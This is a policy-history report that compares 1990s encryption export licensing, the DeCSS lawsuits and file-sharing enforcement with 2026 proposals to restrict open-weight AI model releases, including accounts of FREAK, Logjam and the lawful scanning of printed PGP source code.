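# Encryption export controls and anti-piracy enforcement as precedents for controlling open-weight AI models

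## Open weights and the three precedents

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. In 2026, officials, companies and researchers argued over whether developers should have to test such models before releasing them. A testing rule works only if someone can stop models that skipped or failed the tests from spreading. Governments and industries have tried to restrict the spread of copyable files before. In the 1990s, the United States required licenses to export encryption software. Film studios went to court over DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, and the music and film industries pursued file-sharing services and their users.

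Enforcement is simple for a closed model, which stays on the developer's servers and which customers reach over the internet. The developer can turn off access, as Anthropic did worldwide in June 2026 after a directive from the US Commerce Department. A developer cannot do this with an open-weight model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in July 2026 for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that reviews are ineffective unless models that fail are banned, which requires a way to restrict access to weights. According to MacCarthy, the US government's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open-weight models.

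### What a download contains

A language model turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets their values by adjusting them over a vast number of examples. A user who downloads a model gets mostly a list of those values. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, has about 47 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 94 gigabytes, or twenty single-layer DVDs. The download usually also includes a licence, some documentation, and a few small files that record how the network is laid out and how to cut text into the pieces it processes. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, points out that a release of final weights alone leaves out the training code and the details of the dataset. The recipient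 can therefore run and alter the model but not rebuild it from scratch.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, gives the fullest official account of the effects of releasing model weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report identifies three consequences. First, users can customise the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data). This takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and it works equally well for removing safeguards and for teaching the model a new language. Second, developers can no longer control or see what users do with the model. Third, because the model runs on the user's own machine or on rented servers, users don't have to send data to the developer, which suits a hospital or a bank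 but also means that nobody is watching for misuse.

Removing the file from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, does not affect copies people already have, which they can share by other routes. Mistral itself released Mixtral through BitTorrent, a protocol that lets users' computers send pieces of a file to one another without a central server. NTIA describes BitTorrent as designed to prevent control by any one party.

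Patching fails for a related reason. When a software company fixes a flaw, most users install the fix because the flaw threatens them. But the flaws that safety tests look for in a model, such as giving help with a cyberattack, may be exactly what a malicious user wants, and that user can keep the old version after a corrected one is released.

Hardly anyone in the debate disputes this. In July 2026, more than two hundred companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed Microsoft's open letter against prohibiting open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei, who did not accept the letter's claims about safety, agrees that released weights cannot be withdrawn. So does *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes tiers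 of openness based on a risk assessment. These sources disagree about how to respond.

### Three earlier attempts

An export control is a rule that requires government permission before an item or information goes abroad or to a foreign national. Encryption was controlled because it was on the Munitions List, the State Department's catalogue of military goods, which also covered tanks, missiles and submarines, as a guest on the podcast Darknet Diaries explained. Few civilians noticed while only armies and secretive firms used ciphers. In the 1970s, businesses began to see commercial potential in networked computers, and academics began to study cryptography seriously. The National Security Agency, and later the FBI, sought authority over the spread of this research and the products built on it, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*. The agencies feared that adversaries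 would gain communications the United States could not read. Their licensing covered both source code, the form of a program that people write and read, and object code, the same program translated into machine instructions. A parallel scheme, key escrow, would have let strong encryption circulate as long as a government-certified third party held a spare key. The case for key escrow collapsed in 1997, according to the think tank New America. The export restrictions were mostly gone by 2000.

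Film studios sold DVDs scrambled with a system called CSS, and licensed players held the keys to unscramble them. In late 1999, a short program called DeCSS appeared online that unscrambled them without a licence. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, had written it with others. It let people copy films, and it also let them play their own discs on computers running Linux, for which no licensed player was on sale. Concerned about the copying, the studios sued website operators under an anti-circumvention law, which bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works or distributing tools that do so. The program was public before any judge saw it, so the studios were asking the courts to remove something people had already begun to copy.

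File sharing set the record companies, and later the film studios, against large numbers of ordinary people. Napster, launched in 1999, let users download songs directly from one another's computers while the company ran a central index of the files. The record companies believed the free copies were replacing sales. They first pursued the services under secondary liability, which makes a service legally responsible for what its users do with it, and from 2003 the American companies also sued individual users. Napster's index was a chokepoint, meaning a step that most users must pass through and that a government can regulate. Later systems did without such a chokepoint. BitTorrent came out of that period, and Mistral later used it to publish Mixtral.

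### Who draws the comparison in 2026

By July 2026, the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had announced its large open model Kimi K3 the week before Uren's article. Most commentators who looked for historical precedents turned to the 1990s.

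The usual reading of these precedents is that software controls are futile. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, make the standard argument that cryptographic knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, industry pushed back, and the controls failed. They say open-weight models raise "the same problem in a new form", and add that experts take the knowledge with them when they move between countries. A writer for ISACA, a professional body for information security and audit, argues more broadly that nobody can put export controls on mathematics. Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, stresses that the American rules bound only American vendors and their overseas customers, since strong encryption was already available abroad. Weeraman also says the June directive to Anthropic applies the same doctrine that once treated showing cryptographic source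 code to a foreigner as an export. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that controls have worked far less well on digital goods in general than on physical ones.

Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* takes its lesson from key escrow instead. The Clipper Chip, the government's design for encryption with a spare key, would have weakened security for the honest users who adopted it, while criminals and hostile states used something else. Coin Center, which lobbies for cryptocurrency, thinks safety rules for American models would weaken defenders in the same way. This argument is narrower than the one about copying, and it applies only to rules that leave defenders with worse tools, which a requirement to test models before release need not do.

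Writers who agree that copying defeats controls still recommend different policies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that weights are more like encryption than like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and recommends governing the hardware, which inspectors can find and count. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, considers weights far harder to control than quantum computers, whose refrigerators and shielding are bulky and traceable. Stout would have the companies that sell access to closed models police their own customers, because they can see accounts and query patterns long before a regulator can. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* rejects restriction altogether, citing a recent test. After Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same codebases by running older open models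 in parallel. This is decent evidence that restricting one model does not restrict a capability, but weaker evidence about weights themselves, since nobody had published the weights of Mythos.

A June 2026 analysis in Tech Policy Press reads the same decade differently. It holds that the policy debates after the encryption lawsuits, including Bernstein, which concerned whether source code is speech, settled that a government can control intangible code. This is compatible with Woodward and Rogoyski's account, because they write about results and the analysis is about legal authority. A state can have every right to license a file and still fail to stop its spread. Neither account measures the effect of the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski give the encryption controls one paragraph and do not ask how much strong encryption the rules kept out of ordinary products in the years before they fell.

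MacCarthy, who wants the government's risk review to include open models, draws on the piracy precedent. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that people say the same of gun laws, and that governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images anyway. He thinks a ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would not want to go. Khawam (2026) takes a middle position in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that developers do lose control on publication but that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints".

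### Four things a control might aim at

Much of this disagreement comes from people judging controls against different goals. A control on a copyable file might aim at any of four:

- Preventing first publication. The rule falls on the developer while the weights are still on its own servers. It has to hold every time, because one release is enough to defeat it.
- Removing a published file. The rule falls on the publisher, on hosts such as Hugging Face and on anyone who reposts the file. Complete success would mean that no copy survived anywhere.
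- Reducing ordinary use. The rule falls on companies, cloud providers and the general public. Success comes by degrees, and thousands of surviving copies need not matter if most people do not bother with them.
- Keeping the file from a few dangerous actors. Success depends on a handful of people who will go to some trouble to get it, and a ninety-nine per cent fall in downloads means little if they are in the remaining one per cent.

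Judged against this list, Peng and MacCarthy are partly arguing about different people. Peng objects that the ban would miss the dangerous few. MacCarthy's reply about the underground is mainly a claim about everyone else, and it is plausible for them. Amodei makes the same kind of objection as Peng to a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models. He argues that such a ban does nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons because the people who would carry them out are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

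MacCarthy also says that dangerous actors would struggle, since they would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban can reach. The claim about platforms is too strong, because Mixtral was released over BitTorrent with no platform involved. The claim about servers is more plausible, because a person may have the weights but no hardware to run them on. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work. How much this helps a ban depends on the size of the model and how much the person needs to use it, and a few hours on rented machines in another country might be enough.

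Each precedent corresponds roughly to one of the four aims. The DeCSS suits mainly sought removal, and the campaign against file sharing mainly targeted ordinary use. Encryption licensing sought to deny strong ciphers to foreign adversaries by restricting what American programmers could publish abroad. The claim that "the 1990s controls failed" therefore means that they failed at denial. Whether they also failed to slow the spread of encryption among ordinary users is a separate question, with its own evidence.

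A testing rule belongs with the first aim because of timing. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be, and it recommended monitoring. Its staff also admitted that proof of a danger might appear only after someone had built or released a model that posed it. By then a government can only try to remove the model, discourage its use, or pursue particular people. Acting earlier means reaching every developer able to produce such a model, including those in China. MacCarthy and Amodei both say that effective control of dangerous models would need Beijing's cooperation, and both think a narrow agreement is possible.

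## How the United States licensed encryption exports

The American licensing system applied before release, as a testing rule for AI models would have to. Companies had to seek permission before selling encryption abroad, and officials could refuse, delay or bargain over the design. The most thorough study from the period is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress commissioned. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members held security clearances, as Diffie and Landau recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005), so the committee could hear the intelligence agencies' case as well as the industry's.

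The committee concluded that the controls had two main purposes. One was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption, though officials accepted that they would eventually lose some access to foreign communications. The other was to let officials see and influence what companies were building. Neither purpose required stopping every copy, so the existence of strong encryption abroad does not by itself show that the controls failed.

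### Applying for permission

Until late 1996, the United States controlled encryption exports through the Munitions List, which covered any software able to keep information secret. The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) also claimed control over products that contained no encryption but had an interface for adding it. Every export needed specific approval from the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls, and the licence named the product and the customer. This worked badly for software, because manufacturers often sell through resellers who do not know the final buyer or do not want to reveal the buyer's identity.

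A company could try to get its product off the Munitions List by asking the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" ruling on which agency's list governed it. If the company succeeded, the product moved to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce usually reviewed a product once, after which the company could sell it to most buyers without asking again. Unlike the State Department, Commerce had to decide within 120 days, had to consider whether foreign companies already sold something equivalent, and could have to defend its decision in court. Even a successful request usually moved only the object code. The source code, which a foreign programmer could modify more easily, generally stayed on the Munitions List.

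A product that stayed on the list went through case-by-case review. The NSA judged the effect on national security, but the State Department could refuse on foreign policy grounds even if the NSA did not object. In one case the National Research Council heard about, an American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China. The State Department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. Officials did not have to explain their decisions, and their reasons were sometimes classified.

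Companies and officials described this process so differently that the committee devoted a section to the mismatch. Officials said that they approved nearly all applications, within days or a few weeks. Companies said that the important decisions came earlier, in informal talks with the NSA, and that they did not apply when those talks went badly. Both accounts can be true, because the NSA measured processing time from the formal application, after the company had already negotiated any changes to the product. An approval rate calculated this way leaves out every product that a company weakened or abandoned in advance, so it is a poor measure of how strict the system was.

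Companies had asked for years to have encryption export licensing moved to the Commerce Department, and in late 1996 President Clinton moved most of it, but not under the ordinary Commerce rules. The State and Defense Departments, the NSA and the FBI all kept a right to review applications, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains, and the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce too. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), an opinion that the court later withdrew, describes the new procedure. Officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. A company could appeal inside the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time". It could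 challenge the final decision in court only if it claimed a violation of its constitutional rights, as the mathematician Daniel Bernstein did.

The old rules left it unclear whether putting a program on an American website was an export. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that it was acceptable if the site admitted only visitors from the United States and Canada, or if the file's name changed every few minutes and a notice beside it restricted the program to those two countries. From 1996, the new rules made it clear that posting encryption software where foreigners could reach it was an export.

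### The 40-bit threshold

The most important exception to these controls came from a 1992 agreement between the government and the software industry. It let mass-market software move to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction almost automatically if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

A key is the secret number used to scramble and unscramble a message. Each bit of a key is either 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 bits. If the cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works, which on average means trying half of them. Each added bit doubles the work, so going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000.

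In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows the time needed to break longer keys at that speed and the year each length became broadly exportable for general use.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to test them all on that computer | Broadly exportable from |
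|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | about 2,700 years | 1998 |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | about 13 trillion trillion years | 2000 |

An agency with ten thousand such computers could have tried every 56-bit key in about a hundred days. At 128 bits, no number of computers would have helped. A threshold between these lengths could in principle separate messages a well-funded agency can read from messages nobody can read, but 40-bit keys were too short to keep out even amateurs. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA had already broken the 40-bit encryption on a test order sent to Netscape's online shop, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. He pointed out that many people had access to that much computing power.

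The committee found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The conditions attached to it were more carefully designed. The State Department sent each applicant test data and a key, and checked that the product encrypted the data correctly. The product also had to prevent users from altering the encryption or swapping in a stronger version. The public-key part of the system, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, was limited to 512 bits, a limit that became important again in 2015. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys to give the same protection, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value.

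Even weak encryption somewhat hindered intelligence agencies. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording. If even a few per cent of the world's messages had used 40-bit keys, the agencies could have broken any one message but would have struggled to tell which to break. This helps explain why officials resisted a standard that looked useless to everyone else.

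### Weaker products at home

American law did not limit the encryption that Americans could buy or use at home. Companies sold them weaker products anyway, because the export rules made it cheapest to sell a single weak version. About half of the American industry's sales were abroad. Writing a second version with longer keys cost relatively little, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions cost much more. If a company sold a stronger version at home, foreign customers could also see that theirs was worse.

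Netscape made two versions of its web browser. The version sold in boxes in the United States and Canada supported 128-bit keys. The downloadable version had to stay within the export limit because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans chose the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American users could replace it, but the committee expected many would not.

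Other products lost features that the rules did not restrict. Kerberos, a system for checking the identity of users on a network, contained a small amount of encryption code. Most sites that distributed it removed all of that code, including the part that did the identity checks, to avoid trouble with export rules. One company told the committee that it had taken all the cryptography out of a product after looking at the licensing process. Small firms without lawyers were the most likely to remove code this way.

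Some companies refused to weaken their products. C2Net, a maker of security software, hired programmers outside the United States to write its encryption there. Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008) quotes C2Net's founder as recalling that most other firms "opted to sell broken products to their overseas customers".

The effect on Americans was at least partly intentional. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration had no power to limit encryption at home, so it used export rules to influence what companies sold domestically. The FBI told the National Research Council that the rules had quite possibly held back domestic sales of encryption.

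### From 40 bits to the 2000 rules

In late 1996 the government offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a new name for key escrow. The 56-bit cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, had been a federal standard since 1977. In June 1997 the government also let Netscape and Microsoft sell 128-bit software to banks for financial transactions, according to O'Reilly's *Political Aspects of Cryptography*. Banks had long received special treatment because officials accepted that the financial system needed strong protection.

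The key-recovery bargain ended before its two years were up. In September 1998 the government let companies export 56-bit products without the promise. By then, Diffie and Landau write, users around the world had come to expect 128 bits. Stronger ciphers cost no more to build or run than weak ones, so customers saw no reason to accept less. The administration then persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to exempt mass-market products only up to 64 bits. But each member applied the common list at its own discretion, and European governments became less willing to follow Washington after reports that an American-led surveillance network was intercepting commercial communications.

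In 1999, a bill to loosen encryption export controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. Before the full House could vote, the administration announced that it would make similar changes itself, which let it keep the power to change the rules again. Diffie and Landau also give some credit for the loosening to open-source software, whose scattered contributors were hard to license, and to the military, which wanted to buy commercial products with good security.

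The rules of January 2000 largely replaced the key-length test with tests based on the product and the customer. A company selling a retail product, meaning one sold widely without customisation, submitted it for a single review and could ship after thirty days if it heard nothing. A programmer who posted open-source encryption online had only to notify the government. In July 2000, after the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners, the United States dropped the licence requirement for exports to the EU and several other countries.

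After giving up control over ordinary buyers, the government kept it over the customers whose communications it most wanted to intercept. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern". The Department of Commerce kept all three requirements when it updated the rules in 2002. Products for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail, and Diffie and Landau observe that national communications systems were the main target of American interception.

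### Did the controls fail?

The main argument that the export controls failed is that encryption was widely available despite them. By March 1996 a survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, many of them foreign, and strong programs such as PGP were free on the internet. American companies could also avoid the rules legally, for example by selling a program without encryption, source code included, to a foreign partner that then added its own. Major powers designed their own ciphers, some practically unbreakable, which American licensing could not affect.

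The National Research Council accepted all of this and still found that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the rules had limited what they sold abroad. Foreign companies had not filled the gap, because few of them built encryption into the word processors, browsers and office software that people bought. Most foreign products were separate security programs, which were less convenient and so less used. Some were also badly made, including a British program that accepted a single-character key.

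Evidence from the United States complicates this finding, because Americans could legally use any encryption they liked and few of them used much. The committee concluded that the export rules and indifference to security probably both contributed, but it could not determine how much. Normally one could estimate the rules' effect by comparing the uncontrolled market at home with the controlled markets abroad, but companies had shipped the weak versions at home too, so the rules affected both markets.

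Diffie and Landau go further than the committee, calling export control "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography, both abroad and in the United States. This finding suits their argument, since both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in exports, and the harm to Americans was one of their main objections to the policy. But they also describe other causes of the limited use of cryptography. Encryption needs a large investment before it is useful, and it brings little benefit until nearly everyone has it, which would have discouraged buyers under any export rules.

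Nobody in this literature measured the delay, but Netscape's browser allows a rough estimate for one product. Americans could buy the 128-bit version by February 1996, while most foreign customers had to wait about four years, until the January 2000 rules. Foreign customers willing to get a smuggled copy could have it much sooner.

The value of the delay to the government depends on whom it affected. The committee thought that large corporations and rich governments could develop their own encryption, while smaller companies and poorer governments were more likely to buy what was on the market. The controls therefore had little effect on the most capable adversaries and probably more on less capable ones. They also affected the general public, whose habits mattered to the intelligence agencies. The committee said that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat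 to national security, but that twenty million might. By that standard, the policy achieved much of what its designers wanted, because it kept strong encryption out of popular products, even though it left such encryption freely available elsewhere.

Export licensing also caused losses, which the committee struggled to measure. Its estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. The committee considered the low figure plausible and expected it to grow. Licensing also weakened some companies' security. In one case, burglars broke into a multinational company's office in China and apparently copied its computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it difficult to use because a Chinese company owned the site.

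### FREAK and Logjam

Other problems appeared fifteen years after the rules changed. Web browsers and servers protect their connections with a protocol called TLS, the successor to Netscape's SSL. When connecting, the browser lists the kinds of encryption it supports and the server picks one. To comply with the export rules, the protocols' designers had included "export-grade" options with public keys of at most 512 bits. Adrian points out in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016) that these options were still in TLS 1.0, the 1999 standard. After 2000 nobody needed them, but many server operators left them switched on so old software could still connect.

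In March 2015, researchers at INRIA, Microsoft Research and IMDEA announced an attack called FREAK. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that an attacker positioned between a browser and a server could force them to use export-grade encryption instead of strong encryption. The attack worked only if the server accepted export-grade keys and the browser had a bug that made it accept one it had not asked for. Many browsers had this bug, including Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome. The attacker could then break the 512-bit key and read or change the traffic. Researchers broke the key of the NSA's public website for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

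Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that still accepted export-grade keys. On the day of the announcement, 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted them, as did 26.3 per cent of all secure web servers and 9.6 per cent of the million most popular domains. A later scan found that the share had fallen to 6.5 per cent among the trusted servers, but only to 8.5 per cent among the popular domains.

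Logjam, which researchers announced later in 2015, needed no bug in the browser because the flaw was in TLS itself. It concerned Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key in public using a large prime number. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe how it worked:

1. The attacker intercepts the browser's opening message and changes it to request export-grade Diffie-Hellman.
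2. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and signs it. The signature does not cover the type of encryption the server has chosen.
3. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman and passes it on. The browser sees a valid signature and accepts the weak prime.
4. The attacker works out the secret key and takes over the connection.

The last step was feasible because most of the computation depends only on the prime, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites used the same one. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about seventy seconds. Logjam affected 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular domains and 3.4 per cent of all servers with trusted certificates.

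These percentages count exposed servers, and neither attack was easy to carry out. The attacker had to control part of the network between the victim and the site, which Virus Bulletin considered more practical for a state than for an ordinary criminal. But the old encryption put users of strong encryption at risk just by remaining available, even though hardly anyone used it. In the scans by Adrian and colleagues, only 118 of the popular sites would have chosen a 512-bit prime in a normal connection with a modern browser, compared with about 45,100 if an attacker forced the choice.

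The export rules, the programmers who left the bugs and the operators who never turned off the old options all share the blame. Adrian and colleagues place most of it on the decision to weaken encryption deliberately. They write that the designers meant export-grade keys to be breakable only by the NSA, but after two decades of better computers and algorithms, many others could break them too. Browser makers and server operators fixed most of the problem fairly quickly. In 2016, according to the talk abstract on InfoconDB, 2 per cent of trusted servers were still vulnerable to FREAK, 1 per cent to Logjam and 16 per cent to DROWN, a third attack related to export encryption.

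### What carries over to model weights

Licensing worked on companies that officials could identify and that had something to lose. Some firms would criticise the system to the National Research Council only in confidence, because they feared for their next licence application. The developers of the largest AI models are similar companies, so requiring a licence before release could probably hold back American developers. It would do much less to stop people from modifying and reposting weights that are already public, just as the encryption rules did little to stop scattered open-source programmers. The delay in the 1990s also depended on foreign companies failing to fill the gap. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI could fill a similar gap in AI much sooner.

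Any threshold for model weights would also become outdated, probably faster than the 40-bit limit did. That limit lost one bit of protection each time the price of computing halved, yet the government took six years to raise it for general use. Even a rule letting travellers carry encryption software on their laptops took two years to write, which senior officials agreed was far too long. If regulators set a threshold by the computing power used in training, developers who learn to train more efficiently could build dangerous models below it, while a threshold based on what a model can do would eventually cover ordinary models. Key length was at least a number that everyone could check. Judging whether a model is dangerous would need more discretion, and the companies of the 1990s complained about discretion more than almost anything else.

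The lesson of FREAK and Logjam applies less directly to AI models. Those attacks worked because two computers had to agree on a common standard, and an attacker could push them towards the weakest one. A deliberately weakened model does not weaken other models in this way, but it could affect the products that businesses build on it. Suppose a rule led developers to release models that were worse at finding security flaws, and companies used those models to check their software. If regulators later dropped the rule, the developers could publish better weights, but each company would still have to replace the old model and check its software again. That could take years. Fifteen years after web server operators stopped needing export-grade encryption, more than a third of trusted servers still allowed it.

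## The printed PGP source code

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) is an email encryption program that the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released in 1991. The licensing rules classed it as a munition, but copies spread abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe produced a lawful copy by scanning PGP's source code from printed books, which the rules did not cover.

### The 1991 release and the investigation

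Zimmermann rushed to finish the first version of PGP because of Senate Bill 266, an anti-crime bill. The bill included a non-binding statement that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read users' messages. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) explains that he gave PGP away free so that strong encryption would be in circulation before the government could suppress it. The bill's non-binding statement was defeated soon afterwards.

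In June 1991 someone posted PGP to Usenet, an international network of discussion groups. Zimmermann consistently denied putting the program on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reported that his lawyer said he "gave it to friends". Programmers in many countries then rewrote PGP until little of his original code remained. By late 1994 Zimmermann was calling it the worldwide standard for encrypted email, and he thought the government's attempt to restrict it had made it more popular.

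Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, for about three years over its spread abroad. In January 1996 they closed the case without charges and declined to explain why, so no court ruled on whether posting a program on an American network counted as exporting it. One of the prosecutors, William Keane, warned people not to conclude that the internet was "now free for export" (relayed in McCullagh, 1996). Under the new rules at the end of that year, such posting counted as an export.

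The investigation still frightened people. In his 1994 acknowledgements, Zimmermann left out Hal Finney, who had worked on the second version of PGP, because Finney lived in the United States and prosecutors could easily have reached him.

### The 1995 book

In March 1994 the State Department decided that it had no authority over *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included source code for several strong ciphers. Zimmermann thought the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. In 1995 MIT Press published *PGP Source Code and Internals*, which contained the whole program in print. In the preface, Zimmermann wrote that readers could scan the code back into a computer, and that he was asking the State Department for the same ruling Schneier's book had received.

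Booksellers abroad sold the book without waiting for the answer. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, the mathematician Hortmann described how his students at the University of Bremen had scanned the book by September 1995, producing about 150 megabytes of page images. He planned to keep every intermediate file to prove that the code had come from the book rather than an illegal download. He also wanted to check the legal position in Germany before publishing anything. The students could have downloaded PGP in minutes, so the purpose of the scanning was to get a copy with a lawful origin.

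### The exemption for print

US export law does not usually control information that is already public, a principle called the published-information exclusion, but the government refused to apply it to encryption software. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), which set out the new Commerce Department rules, did exempt any "printed book or other printed material" containing encryption source code. The same code on a floppy disk or CD-ROM still needed a licence. The government said it controlled encryption software for its ability to encrypt, regardless of any information it also conveyed, and printed code cannot encrypt anything until someone enters it into a computer.

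The bureau added that it was still considering whether to control "scannable" printed code and reserved the right to do so. The Ninth Circuit later noted that this left some doubt about whether printed publications were really exempt.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that sponsored one of the lawsuits against the controls, gave a less flattering explanation in *Scanning the Source Code* (1998). It argued that officials left books alone because they expected to lose in court if they censored them, whereas judges might accept controls on less familiar technologies. EFF was guessing at the government's motives, but its explanation fits the awkward wording of the rule, which gave up control over books while keeping the option to take it back. The exemption was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) more than a decade later.

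### Twelve volumes in 1997

The 1997 project used a newer version, PGP 5.0, and had a different publisher and different volunteers from the 1995 book. Zimmermann's company, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., published the source code in 12 printed volumes with more than 6,000 pages in total, giving peer review as the reason. Activists bought the books in the United States in June and took them to Norway, where Ståle Schumacher, who ran the international PGP website, organised the scanning.

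The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that an electronic copy of PGP 5.0 had already appeared on a server in the Netherlands, and presumed that someone had exported it illegally. Schumacher's version took much longer, but he said that "everything about this is perfectly legal".

The company had designed the pages for scanning. Its tools printed a visible symbol for each tab, although proofreaders still could not see how many spaces followed a tab. They also gave every line and every page a checksum, a short code calculated from the text. If the scanning software misread a character, the scanned line's checksum would not match the printed one, so a volunteer would know which line to check. Lucky Green (1997), in *Re: New PGP signatures*, asked for proofreaders outside the United States to take 100 pages each. They needed a computer that could run the checking programs, but no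 scanner.

Proofreading the scanned code was still slow. Antonomasia (1997), a proofreader, complains in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* that the scanning software expected ordinary English and turned "cfb", the name of an encryption method, into "cib". It also misread some checksums, so a line could fail the check even when its code was correct. Comments, which programmers write for human readers and computers ignore, took up perhaps 30 per cent of the proofreading effort.

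About twenty people finished the last pages in August at a hackers' festival in the Netherlands and uploaded the result. Financial Cryptography estimates that the whole effort took more than 70 people over 1,000 hours, or roughly ten minutes a page. The lawful copy reached the internet about eight weeks after the books went on sale.

Once the code was online, nobody else had to scan it. In 1998, EFF used PGP's scanning tools to publish the designs for a machine that broke 56-bit encryption. It also planned to link from its American website to any electronic copy that appeared abroad, because the Commerce Department had said such links were not exports.

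### Karn v. Department of State

Phil Karn, a network engineer, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography* in February 1994. A week after the department cleared the book, he asked about a floppy disk holding the source code printed in it. In May the department ruled that the disk was a munition, and Karn later challenged the distinction between print and disk in court.

The department's explanation changed as Karn appealed. According to EFF's summary of the correspondence, officials first objected that the disk was not an exact copy of the book, because each program was in its own file, which made it easier to compile (translate into object code). In October the State Department (1994) called the code "of such a strategic level" that it needed a licence. The following June the State Department (1995) gave the argument it would later use in court, that the disk was controlled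 because it "can function to encrypt communications" and not because it contained information.

Karn sued in September 1995 and lost six months later. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) dismissed the challenge to the classification itself because Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items the executive put on the Munitions List. That left two constitutional claims to decide.

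Judge Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the source code and its comments. He found that the government was controlling the disk because of what it could do, not because of the ideas it expressed. The restriction therefore had to pass only a fairly lenient test from a 1968 case about burning draft cards. Under that test, the government had to be acting within its powers, serving an important interest, and restricting speech no more than that interest required. Karn objected that the same ciphers were already available abroad. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he would not review.

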